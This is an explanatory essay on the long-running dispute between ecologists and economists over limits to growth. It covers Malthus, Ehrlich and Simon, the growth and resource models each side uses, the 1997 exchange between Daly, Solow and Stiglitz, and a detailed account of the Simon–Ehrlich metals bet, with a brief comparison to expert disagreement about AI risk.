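# Economists, ecologists and the limits to growth: a lasting split between experts and its use as a comparison for AI risk

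## Two camps of experts and what they disagree about

Since the 1960s, ecologists and economists have disagreed about whether a growing human population can keep consuming more without ruining the resources and ecosystems it lives on. Many ecologists expect the planet's limits to end growth, possibly through famine or ecological collapse. Many economists answer that rising prices, substitute materials and invention hold off scarcity. The biologist Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University and the economist Julian Simon of the University of Maryland, both Americans, became the public faces of the dispute. It has continued after their deaths, Simon's in February 1998 and Ehrlich's, at 93, on 13 March 2026.

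On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American scientific journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich. Angry replies followed about two weeks later. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, objected on the conservative news site Townhall. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, complained on a climate-sceptic blog that Ehrlich had gone a quarter of a century without admitting that he was wrong. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the tribute gave Ehrlich's most influential book one paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, and left out his support for coercive sterilisation in India. By contrast, Sustainable Population Australia, a campaign group whose statement appears in MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, held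 that the five billion people added since 1968 bore out the general thrust of his work. Most of these writers are journalists or campaigners, so the episode is better evidence of strong public feeling than of expert opinion.

### From Malthus to Simon

The argument began with the economist Thomas Malthus. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he reasoned that an unchecked population multiplies, while farmers can raise their output only by steady increments. He concluded that population growth strains the food supply until hunger, disease or fewer births check it. Britain's population has grown many times over since 1800 without the mass starvation this reasoning implies. *Resource Scarcity*, a page of Penn State course notes, classes Malthus's argument as "resource pessimism", the belief that humanity is always close to running out of something important.

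Ehrlich came to the subject as an entomologist. He earned a degree in zoology at the University of Pennsylvania and a doctorate in entomology at the University of Kansas, and joined Stanford in 1959, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences obituary, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). His scientific reputation rests on his studies of butterflies and on a 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven about coevolution, the process by which interacting species, such as caterpillars and the plants they eat, drive each other's evolution. In 1990 he shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields the Nobel prizes don't cover.

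Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote *The Population Bomb* after a visit to Delhi in 1966, though the publisher put only his name on the cover. It appeared in May 1968 and sold between two and three million copies. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which did not happen, and he called for population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. He never withdrew the main claim, and in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) judged the book's basic message "even more important today" than when they wrote it.

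In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), published in *Nature*, the geographer Danny Dorling says the couple's work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and also helped to spread access to contraception and abortion. According to Demsas, the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977. It is hard to establish how far one American book influenced officials in Delhi or Beijing. Still, much of the anger in 2026 comes from the charge that the work encouraged these policies, which is separate from the charge that its forecasts were bad.

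In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, officials and business people. The team used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In many runs, the simulated world grew past its carrying capacity (the largest population an environment can support indefinitely) and then declined, a pattern known as overshoot. North (1998), in *Obituary*, connects that book to the *Global 2000 Report* of 1980, in which Carter administration officials warned of a more crowded and polluted world by the end of the century.

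Simon set out to answer all of this. He had studied experimental psychology at Harvard and business economics at Chicago, worked in advertising, and written a manual on running a mail-order business. According to *Simon, Julian*, an encyclopedia entry, he first accepted the conventional Malthusian view and then gave it up because of his own research. In the 1960s he had worked on ways to market birth control. His doubts grew when he read the economists Simon Kuznets and Richard Easterlin, who found no sign in the historical record that population growth held back economic growth. Simon is one participant who did change his mind because of evidence, although he did so before he had a public reputation to defend.

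In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and he won. In 1981 he published *The Ultimate Resource*, whose title refers to human skill and imagination. North acknowledges that few of Simon's ideas were new. The economist Peter Bauer had said much the same about resources, and Ester Boserup had argued in the 1960s that even primitive farmers often respond quickly when there are more people to feed. Simon made such ideas famous when prevailing opinion was against them.

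Neither Ehrlich nor Simon had trained in the subjects they became famous for debating. Ehrlich wrote his doctoral thesis on the anatomy and classification of butterflies, and Simon wrote his on how a university library should store its books.

### The limits view and the adaptation view

The limits view, common among ecologists, is that finite resources and ecosystems will halt or reverse growth in population and consumption. In a passage reproduced on the Environment & Society Portal, the Ehrlichs wrote that their book had introduced millions of people to "the Earth's finite capacity to sustain human civilization". People who hold this view start from a quantity, such as farmland, fresh water or the waste an ecosystem can absorb, and ask how many people it will support.

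The adaptation view, common among economists, is that prices, substitution and invention relieve scarcity faster than growth creates it. Simon laid out the steps in the conclusion to the revised edition of *The Ultimate Resource*. More people with higher incomes want more of a material, so its price rises. The higher price gives inventors and entrepreneurs a reason to look for new deposits, better methods or substitutes. Many fail at their own expense, but some succeed, and the price ends up lower than before the shortage. Simon added that people must be free to trade and secure in their property for this to happen. He also believed that the shortage leaves everyone better off than if it had never occurred, a stronger claim than the adaptation view requires.

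Lester Brown, then president of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, attributed the difference to training. He told the *New York Times* for its obituary of Simon that biologists and ecologists look at population in terms of carrying capacity, and that "Julian was not handicapped by being either" (reprinted in Bradley, 2010, *Remembering Julian Simon (1932–1998)*). Simon thought the difference came from whether a person sees the world as a closed system or an open one. He denied that the Earth's boundaries limit what people can use because, as the editors of Econlib, an online economics library, summarise him, that would rule out resources from beyond the Earth. He added that no scientific test could decide which of the two pictures is better for thinking about resources. If he was right, the dispute in its most general form has no empirical answer, but claims about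 a particular material over a particular decade can be tested, as Simon's readiness to bet on metals implies.

### Four questions in one dispute

The dispute bundles together at least four questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

One question is whether minerals will run out. Copper and tin have owners who sell them, so a shortage raises the price and rewards anyone who finds more or learns to do without. Simon's mechanism is most plausible here. He argued that tonnes in the ground are the wrong measure of supply because buyers want what a material does, such as copper's ability to carry current. A geologist may object that miners are working ever poorer ores, which take more energy to refine. But if this raised costs faster than invention lowered them, prices should eventually rise.

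Malthus asked whether food would keep pace with population. People can starve because food is scarce, but also because they are too poor to buy it or because a war or a government cuts them off from it. A famine is therefore weak evidence that the world has reached a limit, and a long run of good harvests does not show that everyone has enough to eat.

Ecosystems and the climate raise a different difficulty. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and no market price rises as it deteriorates, so the first link in Simon's chain is missing unless a government supplies it. Cheap, plentiful coal can relieve a shortage of fuel while making the climate problem worse. Naomi Oreskes, in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, recalls that when audiences asked climate scientists what to do, they would answer "Address population growth". She thought this was the wrong focus, since the main cause is greenhouse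 gas from burning fossil fuels, and more than half of the carbon pollution in the atmosphere dates from after 1990. Population still affects total emissions, but emissions per person differ so much between countries that population alone is a poor guide.

The last question, how much nature is worth, is partly about values. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich wanted the world's population to shrink voluntarily, over many decades, to between 1.5 and 2 billion, which would let people choose between big cities and life close to nature. Some economists feared that shrinking populations would bring labour shortages and shaky pensions, but Ehrlich thought those problems far less serious. Simon counted additional lives as a good in themselves. He later described standing at a war memorial near Washington in 1969 and asking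 what business he had trying to prevent the birth of people who might become a Mozart, or might simply enjoy being alive. Two people could agree on every forecast about copper, wheat and temperature and still disagree about this. *The Ultimate Resource Argues in Favor of Population Growth* (Delaney, 2023) says the whole debate reflects differing values and priorities, a description that fits this question well but hardly applies to the price of copper.

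### Economists for limits, scientists for adaptation

Discipline is only a rough guide to opinion, and some economists held the limits view. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist at Vanderbilt University, argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that production turns concentrated energy and ores into dispersed heat and waste, a loss that no invention can reverse without using more energy. His student Herman Daly, later a senior economist at the World Bank, concluded that the economy should settle at a steady size within the ecosystem that contains it. Simon replied to such arguments that the second law of thermodynamics, on which they rest, is a problem only for people who treat the world as closed. His reply has some force for energy, because the Earth receives a constant supply of sunlight, but less for materials, because almost none arrive from outside.

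Economists who do not share Daly's conclusion often accept much of the ecologists' complaint. Most environmental economists agree that markets fail to protect nature when polluters do not pay for the damage, and the usual textbook remedy is a tax or a limit on pollution. William Nordhaus criticized *The Limits to Growth* and later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change; his nephew Ted Nordhaus commemorates him in *The Original Environmental Economist* (2026). Even Simon wrote in *The Ultimate Resource* that people should pay the full cost their activities impose on others, although he thought government action was warranted much less often than environmentalists did.

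Some economists concede the long-run point as well. Resources' *population and natural resource adequacy*, an article from Resources for the Future, a Washington institute that specialises in environmental economics, calls it certain that the Earth would eventually run out of resources, carrying capacity or space if growth never slowed and nothing came in from beyond the planet. Most ecologists would agree. The two camps disagree about whether growth will slow on its own, and how soon the limit would constrain it if it did not.

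Some natural scientists also sided with the economists or used their methods. John Maddox, a physicist by training who was then editor of *Nature*, attacked predictions of catastrophe in *The Doomsday Syndrome* in 1972. Ehrlich named an article on the economic value of tropical forest to coffee growers as his favourite, according to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*. The article puts a price on nature, as an economist would. Simon admitted that he was in a minority among population economists. By his account, most of them had come round in the 1980s to the view that population growth does neither harm nor good in its first few decades, but did not share his expectation of large benefits later.

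### Why philosophers take an interest

When informed people disagree for decades, an outsider who cannot check their work must still decide how much weight to give each side. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and the experts' own credentials, possible biasing interests and past predictions. Each is hard to apply to Ehrlich and Simon. Both held chairs at well-regarded universities, but neither held his for work on mineral supply. Most ecologists side with Ehrlich and most economists with Simon. Each man owed his fame to the position he was defending. The record of past predictions looks the most promising of the five, but it covers metals and harvests much better than ecosystems.

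Philosophers also ask what the experts should do. Some, such as David Christensen and Adam Elga, argue that someone who disagrees with an equally capable and well-informed peer should move towards that peer's opinion. Others, including Thomas Kelly, reply that whoever has reasoned better from the evidence may keep their opinion. In the resource dispute, neither camp readily accepted the other as a peer. Ehrlich and his colleagues wrote in 1980 of economists who knew nothing about geology, while North thought that conservationists had gone beyond their competence by dealing in numbers, which Simon understood better. Experts on artificial intelligence now divide in a similar way. A concerned camp gives a substantial probability to a catastrophe caused by AI, and a sceptical camp gives a very small one. Outsiders have to judge between them in much the same ways.

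## The models each discipline reasons with

Ecologists and economists reason with different equations, each short and correct on its own assumptions. They disagree mostly about a few hard-to-measure numbers in them.

### Logistic growth and overshoot

The usual starting point in ecology is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

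N is the population size, dN/dt is how fast it changes, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity. While N is small, the bracket is close to one and the population grows exponentially. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. If an island can feed 1,000 deer and r is 30% a year, a herd of 100 grows by 27 animals a year, a herd of 500 by 75, and a herd of 900 by 27 again.

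In this model, the herd levels off at 1,000 and stays there. It can overshoot if the animals respond late to scarcity, or if they damage their own food supply and so lower K. Suppose the herd reaches 1,200 by eating lichen that took decades to grow, and the overgrazing lowers K to 900. The herd is now 300 too large instead of 200, it does more damage the next year, and it may end up far below the original 1,000. Something like this happened on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer in 1944. The biologist David Klein counted about 6,000 in 1963 and 42 three years later. The reindeer had eaten most of the lichen, though an exceptionally hard winter also helped to kill them.

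People who hold the limits view think humanity may be in the position of the 1,200 deer. Farmers can pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it and lose topsoil faster than it forms, and still have good harvests for a while. A large, well-fed population is therefore consistent both with the limits view and with a K that is rising or far above the current population. Researchers have to measure the water and the soil to tell which is the case. The computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* linked many feedbacks of this kind.

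Economists object that K is not fixed for humans, who can raise it with inventions such as fertiliser. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses. The curve matched the data very well and implied that the population would never exceed about 197 million. The United States passed that figure in the 1960s and now has about 340 million people. World population growth has slowed from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1% now, much as a logistic curve would suggest. However, it slowed mainly because parents chose to have fewer children as schooling and contraception spread and incomes rose, rather than because food ran short.

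### The impact identity

To get from the number of people to the damage they do, ecologists use an identity that grew out of work by Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren in the early 1970s:

Impact = Population × Affluence × Technology

Affluence is income per person. Technology here means impact per unit of income, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar. If population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, total income grows by about 3% (1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302). Impact per dollar must then fall by about 3% a year to keep total impact level. After fifty years the economy is 4.4 times as large, so impact per dollar must be less than a quarter of today's. Halving total impact over the same period would require impact per dollar to fall by about 4.3% a year.

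No observation could refute this equation, because "technology" is defined as total impact divided by total income. People dispute how the three terms affect one another. The biologist Barry Commoner blamed post-war pollution mainly on new technologies and much less on population. Economists point out that a higher price for a polluting fuel lowers impact per dollar, and that richer voters often demand cleaner air. Technology can also affect consumption, since people may use more light when lamps become more efficient.

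An environmental impact can be unsafe even if it stays constant. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so constant emissions still raise its concentration every year, whereas constant emissions of a pollutant that breaks down within days would lead to a constant concentration.

### Hotelling's rule and the U-shaped price path

Economists treat a mineral in the ground as an asset that its owner can sell now or keep. The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out the consequences in 1931. Joseph Stiglitz, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gives the reasoning in a footnote to his chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979). The owner of a barrel of oil can pump it today and earn the price minus the cost of extraction, or wait and earn next year's margin. If she expects the margin to grow more slowly than money in the bank, she pumps now. If she expects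 it to grow faster, she waits. As many owners do the same, their decisions move today's price until neither choice is better:

(p₁ − c₁)/(1 + r) = p₀ − c₀

Here p is the price, c is the extraction cost and r now stands for the interest rate. The margin, which economists call the scarcity rent, must therefore rise at the rate of interest. At 5% it doubles in about 14 years.

The price can behave differently from the rent. Suppose a barrel sells for $100 and costs $60 to extract, which leaves a rent of $40. Fourteen years later the rent is about $80. If extraction still costs $60, the price has risen to $140. But if better equipment has cut the cost to $20, the price is still $100, even though oil in the ground is worth twice as much as before. So the price can stay flat while oil grows scarcer in Hotelling's sense. To detect that scarcity, economists need figures for rents, which are much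 harder to find than prices.

The rule describes only the path that owners expect rent to follow, given the deposits they know about, so discoveries change that path. When geologists find a large new field, the rent drops at once and starts to climb again from a lower level. If they keep finding new fields, it may never climb far. A substitute also puts a ceiling on the price, since nobody will pay more for oil than for another energy source that does the same job. *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) adds market power and swings in demand to these complications, and treats Hotelling's rule as one of several influences on prices.

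In 1978 the economist Robert Pindyck added exploration to Hotelling's model. As Capliez and colleagues describe it, the price may then follow a U-shaped path. It falls while discoveries are plentiful and extraction methods are improving, and rises once discoveries slow and the remaining deposits cost more to exploit. People living through the first half of the U would see decades of falling prices and could not tell from the prices alone how close the turning point was.

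The turning point can come long before the mineral runs out. Capliez and colleagues cite an estimate that miners could ultimately recover between 5 and 7.5 billion tonnes of copper, far more than the shift to low-carbon energy is expected to need. On that estimate, the question is how much money and energy people will spend, and how much environmental damage they will accept, to extract copper from ever poorer ore.

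Hotelling's approach also gives the distant future very little weight. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar's worth of benefit a century from now is worth less than one cent today. Georgescu-Roegen, in his comments in Smith's volume, compared the market for minerals to an auction of the *Mona Lisa* with only two bidders, one of whom hates Renaissance paintings, so that the other would get it for a few dollars. Future generations want oil too, but they cannot bid. Stiglitz thought this was a fallacy, because today's owner can sell to someone who will sell to a later owner, so future demand raises the price now. Georgescu-Roegen replied that owners look ahead about thirty years at most. Stiglitz's argument works in principle, but only if each owner correctly guesses what the next one will pay.

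### Three cases of substitution

How much harm a shortage does depends on how easily something else can replace the scarce resource. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a mineral becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of machinery to mineral. When σ is zero, they cannot change the ratio at all.

A production function is a formula that links inputs to output. When the elasticity is constant, it takes this form:

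Q = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + bR^((σ−1)/σ) + cL^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Q is output, R is the yearly flow of the resource and L is labour. K now means capital, such as machines and buildings, and a, b and c are weights. A simple example leaves out labour, gives capital and the resource equal weights, and starts with one unit of each, which together yield one unit of output. The table shows how much capital would keep output at one unit as the resource dwindles.

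| Resource left | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Half | No amount is enough | 2 | 1.67 |
| One hundredth | No amount is enough | 100 | 3.61 |
| None | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | 4 |

When σ is below 1, there is a maximum output per unit of resource (two units in this example), however much capital the economy has. A finite stock of the resource can then produce only a finite total output, so consumption must eventually fall towards zero. When σ is above 1, the resource is useful but not essential. When σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas function), production always requires some of the resource, but enough capital can replace almost all of it.

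The first row of the table shows that the three economies need similar amounts of capital when three quarters of the resource is left. Evidence from an economy that has never faced a severe shortage is therefore of little use in determining which column that economy belongs in.

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later won a Nobel prize, took up the subject after being "suckered into reading *The Limits to Growth*". *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix 2019) traces what Solow and Stiglitz did next. In 1974 Solow chose the case σ = 1 because he thought the answers for other values were obvious. If production could do without the resource, there was no problem to study. If output per unit of resource had an upper limit, no positive level of consumption could last forever. Solow thus agreed with the limits view about what such an upper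 limit would imply, but he assumed there was none.

A rough derivation shows what his result depends on. Suppose output is Q = K^α R^β L^γ, where K is capital, R is resources and L is labour. The exponents add up to one, and in competitive markets they equal each input's share of national income. If population and output stay constant and people add the same amount of capital every year, the resource needed in year t shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(α/β). The total needed over all future years is finite only if α is greater than β. So a finite stock can support constant consumption for ever if capital's share of income exceeds the resource's share.

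In most modern economies, capital's share is much larger than the resource's, so the condition looks easy to meet. But the Cobb–Douglas form assumes that machinery can replace resources to a very great extent. If capital's share were 30% and the resource's 5%, an economy that doubled its capital could maintain its output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. Solow's model also leaves out the need to replace machines as they wear out.

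In his own 1974 article, Stiglitz let technology improve at a rate λ while population grew at a rate n. He found that consumption per head can stay constant if n is less than λ/β, where β is the resource share. If that share is 5% and population grows by 1% a year, technology needs to improve by only slightly more than 0.05% a year. Even if σ were below 1, steady progress in getting more out of each tonne of resources would be enough. If engineers could get 2% more out of each tonne every year without end, the economy could use about 2% fewer tonnes every year, and a stock equal to some fifty years of present use would never run out. This depends on whether engineers could sustain such gains for centuries.

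### Simon's theory of invention

In Stiglitz's 1974 model, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people do. Simon tried to explain where improvement comes from, and attributed it to people. A larger population has more potential inventors and more of the shortages that prompt them to invent. Any number of people can also use an idea at once, unlike a tonne of copper. Discovering how to send telephone calls through glass fibre instead of copper wire costs the same whether a million people benefit or a billion.

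In terms of the impact identity, Simon claimed that population growth changes technology. If one extra percentage point of population growth made impact per dollar fall by more than one extra point a year, more people would mean less damage. If it fell by less, more people would mean more damage, as Ehrlich believed. Simon's theory also changes Stiglitz's condition. If the rate of technical progress rises in proportion to population growth, n appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so faster population growth no longer makes the condition harder to meet.

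The theory has some weak points. A child consumes resources from birth but will not invent anything for twenty years or more, a delay Simon acknowledged. Many children never get the schooling that would let them contribute.

Ideas may be getting harder to find as well. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the number of researchers kept rising. A supporter of Simon could say this fits his theory, while a critic could answer that no country can multiply its researchers by eighteen every fifty years for long.

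### The exchange of 1997

The two traditions confronted each other directly in September 1997, in a special issue of *Ecological Economics* that Daly edited. The issue was devoted to Georgescu-Roegen, who had died three years earlier. Costanza (1997) explains in the journal's editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, that Daly's own paper came close to a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, so the journal invited them to reply. It then asked other specialists to comment. Costanza thought the replies raised more questions than they answered.

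The argument behind Daly's challenge came from the physics of heat. A steam engine can never turn all its heat into work. If its steam is at 800 kelvin and its surroundings are at 300, it can convert at most 62.5%, however well it is designed. Georgescu-Roegen concluded in 1975 that technology in general has a ceiling of this kind. Four years later, in Smith's volume, he dismissed the Cobb–Douglas function as a "conjuring trick". He argued that labour and capital work on materials and can reduce waste, but cannot create those materials, and that making more machines uses up still more resources.

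Couix shows that some of these arguments are weaker than others. The objection that machines use up resources does not refute Solow, because in his model new capital comes from output that requires resources. The limit on steam engines does not apply directly to mining or drilling, because the energy people spend pumping oil does not produce the oil. Georgescu-Roegen was also unclear about whether the limit applied to energy, matter or both. His claim that every service requires some minimum of matter or energy still stands. Couix regards it as the real foundation of Georgescu-Roegen's case, but Georgescu-Roegen did not work out how large that minimum is or how it relates to economic value.

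Daly based his version on the conservation of mass. He describes the dispute in his essay collection *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development* (2007). He wrote that a cook following a Cobb–Douglas production function could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. In his view, capital and resources are mostly complements, like an oven and flour, and can replace each other only to the extent that better equipment cuts waste. He was clearly right about output measured in kilograms.

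Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides, not by its weight. A drinks can needed far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier, and a pocket calculator had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery. He also said that economists write their models as if they ran to infinity, "but no one takes these limits seriously", and that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years.

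Several commentators thought Stiglitz had made up this time limit to escape criticism, and Couix partly agrees, because Solow had once implied a much longer horizon. Yet Stiglitz had said something similar in 1979. In Smith's volume he called it obvious that exponential growth cannot continue, since the mass of people would eventually exceed the mass of the Earth, but added that such distant problems were not his concern. At 1% a year, this would take about 3,000 years. Scientific American's *Brother, Can You Spare Me a Planet?*, a polemic against mainstream economics, is therefore unfair to him when it lists a belief in limitless growth among mainstream economists' assumptions. Economists may have invited such charges. In *How Do Economists Really Think About the Environment?*, Fullerton and Stavins (1998) suggest that their colleagues had often failed to state the qualifications behind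 their claims.

Solow's reply included short answers to five questions from Daly, who reprints them in *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development*. Solow agreed that economic activity must obey the conservation of mass, but said that "up until now" this had not controlled the growth of industrial economies. He agreed that the economy depends entirely on the environment for materials and waste disposal, and welcomed attempts to model that dependence. Asked about the entropy law, by which useful energy always decays into useless heat, he called it "of no immediate practical importance" for modelling a brief instant in a small corner of the universe. Daly retorted that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right on this point, because the law affects every power station today as well as the distant fate of the universe.

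By Couix's count, five commentators sided with Daly and Georgescu-Roegen, three took positions in between, and two criticised the tone. Robert Ayres, a physicist by training who was critical of mainstream growth theory, argued that there is no fixed limit to the services a given amount of material can provide, because people can reuse, repair and recycle it. In an earlier paper he had made an exception for food and drink, and Daly asked whether clothing and shelter were not exceptions too. This question seems the most useful part of the exchange, because a single elasticity for the whole economy hides how much needs differ in this respect. A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day and no invention will reduce that to 20, whereas the material needed to send a message has fallen enormously and may fall further.

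Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz started with substitution as a property of their equations and only afterwards looked for real processes that matched it. Their examples, such as switching from oil to solar energy, involve a second resource that the models do not contain. Daly and his allies could not say how much economic value a kilogram of matter or a unit of energy can support.

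In 1974 Solow thought about the very long run in terms of stretching out an exhaustible resource for ever. In 2009 he wrote that it was more realistic to think in terms of a switch to renewable energy. Couix reads this as a concession, although Solow did not mention his critics.

### What past data can estimate

Economists and ecologists can agree on how fast population and income have grown. They disagree about three quantities that the equations do not determine: how far capital can replace nature, the thresholds beyond which ecosystems collapse, and how long invention can keep up its pace.

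Economists have estimated substitutability many times. In 1972, William Nordhaus and James Tobin found elasticities above 1. Stiglitz offered a simpler test in Smith's volume. If σ were well below 1, a resource that became scarcer should take a growing share of national income. Land's share had once been as high as 50% and had become much smaller, even though there were many more people per acre. But he noted that better farming could explain this just as well as easy substitution, because it makes each acre produce more. Whether consumption can be sustained also depends on what happens to σ as the resource becomes very scarce, and past data come mostly from periods when resources were plentiful. Stiglitz expected the margins of error to be "large enough to allow pessimists and optimists to continue arguing their case".

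Georgescu-Roegen illustrated the same difficulty with a medical comparison. Doctors know that arteries harden with age because they have watched millions of people grow old. Someone who had watched only one person, up to the age of thirty, might conclude that arteries never harden. The comparison applies even more strongly to thresholds. Ecologists can study many fisheries and lakes, including some that have collapsed, and estimate the conditions under which others may collapse. But they have only one Earth to study, and its smooth record so far does not show how close it is to a threshold.

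Statisticians can measure the past pace of invention fairly well, for instance by the yearly fall in energy used per dollar of output, but projecting it forward requires judgement. Simon's rule was to assume that a long trend will continue unless there is a convincing reason to expect a change. Ecologists think the Earth's finiteness is such a reason, but Simon pointed out that the Earth had been just as finite throughout the trend.

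For particular processes, physical limits provide a check that does not depend on trends. Aluminium smelters use a little more than twice the theoretical minimum of electricity per tonne. If they improved by 3% a year, the rate in the impact example, they would reach that minimum in about 25 years. Further savings would have to come from thinner cans, from people buying other things, or from recycling, which takes about a twentieth of the energy. Engineers can estimate how much more recycling and can design could save, but it is much harder to forecast what people will want to buy in fifty years.

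## The Simon–Ehrlich bet and the bets that followed

The bet between Simon and Ehrlich grew out of an exchange in *Social Science Quarterly*. In 1969 Ehrlich had said that, if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon complained that Ehrlich kept making such statements without facing the consequences of being wrong, and said he would take the bet. As a more realistic bet, he offered to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control "will not rise in the long run". His opponent could pick any such material and any date more than a year away.

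Ehrlich accepted in partnership with John Holdren, his co-author on the impact identity, and John Harte, another physicist at Berkeley. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. All five had risen in price between 1950 and 1975, so the three men thought they had a good chance of winning. In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), the Ehrlichs wrote that the group had said at the time that metals were poor indicators and that soils, forests, species and groundwater mattered more. The group accepted anyway, to stop Simon from saying that environmental scientists would not back their claims with money. According to the economist David Henderson on Econlib, Simon always admitted that he could lose.

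### The terms and the payment

Ehrlich's group bought, on paper, $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the metals' combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher on 29 September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference. If it was lower, they would pay him. Simon took the larger risk, because a price can triple but cannot fall below zero.

In October 1990 Simon received an envelope from Ehrlich in California containing a cheque for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices. *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014), a review of a book about the wager, adds that Ehrlich enclosed no note.

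Accounts differ on how far the metals had fallen. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes a $1,000 basket that dropped by $576, which would be a fall of 58%. NPR (2014) gives an average fall of 50%, and others give 36%. The consumer price index, which the bettors had agreed to use, accounts for most of the confusion. It stood at 84.0 in September 1980 and at 132.7 in September 1990, so a basket that had merely kept up with inflation would have cost:

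$1,000 × 132.7 / 84.0 ≈ $1,580

If the $576 is in 1990 dollars, it is 36% of $1,580, so the cheque and the 36% figure agree. The metals would then have cost about $1,004 in 1990, almost the same number of dollars as in 1980, which would mean Ehrlich lost because consumer prices in general had risen by 58%.

The figures for individual metals support the same conclusion. Our World in Data finds that tin and tungsten became more than 60% cheaper in real terms, copper about 20% cheaper, and nickel and chromium slightly cheaper. On stakes of $200 per metal, these falls total roughly $300 to $370. That is too little to explain the cheque if the sum is in 1990 dollars, but the upper end is about right if the sum is in 1980 dollars and still has to be multiplied by 1.58 to convert it to 1990 dollars. NPR's figure of 50% fits neither calculation.

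### Why each metal became cheaper

Tin's price fell the most, from $8.72 a pound at the start of the bet to $3.88 at the end. After inflation, this was a fall of 72%, and it accounts for about two fifths of Ehrlich's payment. Since 1956 the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming governments, had tried to hold the price within a fixed range. *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, in The Northern Miner, explains that the council's manager steered the price by buying tin for a stockpile or selling from it, and that each producing country had an output quota. The price climbed steeply after 1972. Mining companies then developed rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the 1980s Brazil supplied roughly a quarter of the world's tin.

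Tin was also losing buyers. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported in October 1990 that tin plate for cans used 30% of the world's tin, down from 45% in the postwar years, because can makers had switched to aluminium. The Council kept buying tin until it ran out of money in October 1985. By the following March, the price had dropped from $5.50 a pound to $2.50.

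Tin was therefore an odd choice for a bet about materials outside government control. High prices did lead to new mines and substitutes, as Simon said they would. But governments had helped to keep those prices high, and prices later fell partly because that support ended. The episode is good evidence that producers and buyers respond to high prices, but weaker evidence that they can overcome a shortage of ore.

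The real price of tungsten also fell by more than half. In a March 1991 newspaper column, Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, listed some of the substitutes, including hard ceramics that replaced tungsten steel and fluorescent lamps that replaced tungsten bulbs (Meadows 1991). The ceramics probably mattered more, because lamp filaments use only a small part of the world's tungsten. China, which has the largest known reserves, also exported much more tungsten in the 1980s, and many Western mines closed because they could not match its prices.

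Copper offers the clearest examples of invention. Meadows named microchips, satellite signals and glass fibre as replacements for copper wire. *Material Substitution*, a set of case studies of industries that used tin, reports that plumbers installed plastic pipe and car makers replaced copper and brass radiators with aluminium ones. Yet copper's real price fell by only about a fifth, and whether it fell or rose depends on the dates chosen. The Ehrlichs pointed out that a ton cost $1,970 in 1975 and $2,166 in 1989, in 1980 dollars. Those dates also favoured their case, since 1975 was a recession year and 1989 was near the top of a boom.

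Nickel and chromium go mainly into stainless steel, so their prices rise and fall with industrial activity. Our World in Data finds that, on yearly averages, both would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended in 1989. The measured change in chromium's price also depends heavily on the price series used. In one account of the bet, it fell from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, a drop of 40% after inflation, which is far more than the yearly averages show.

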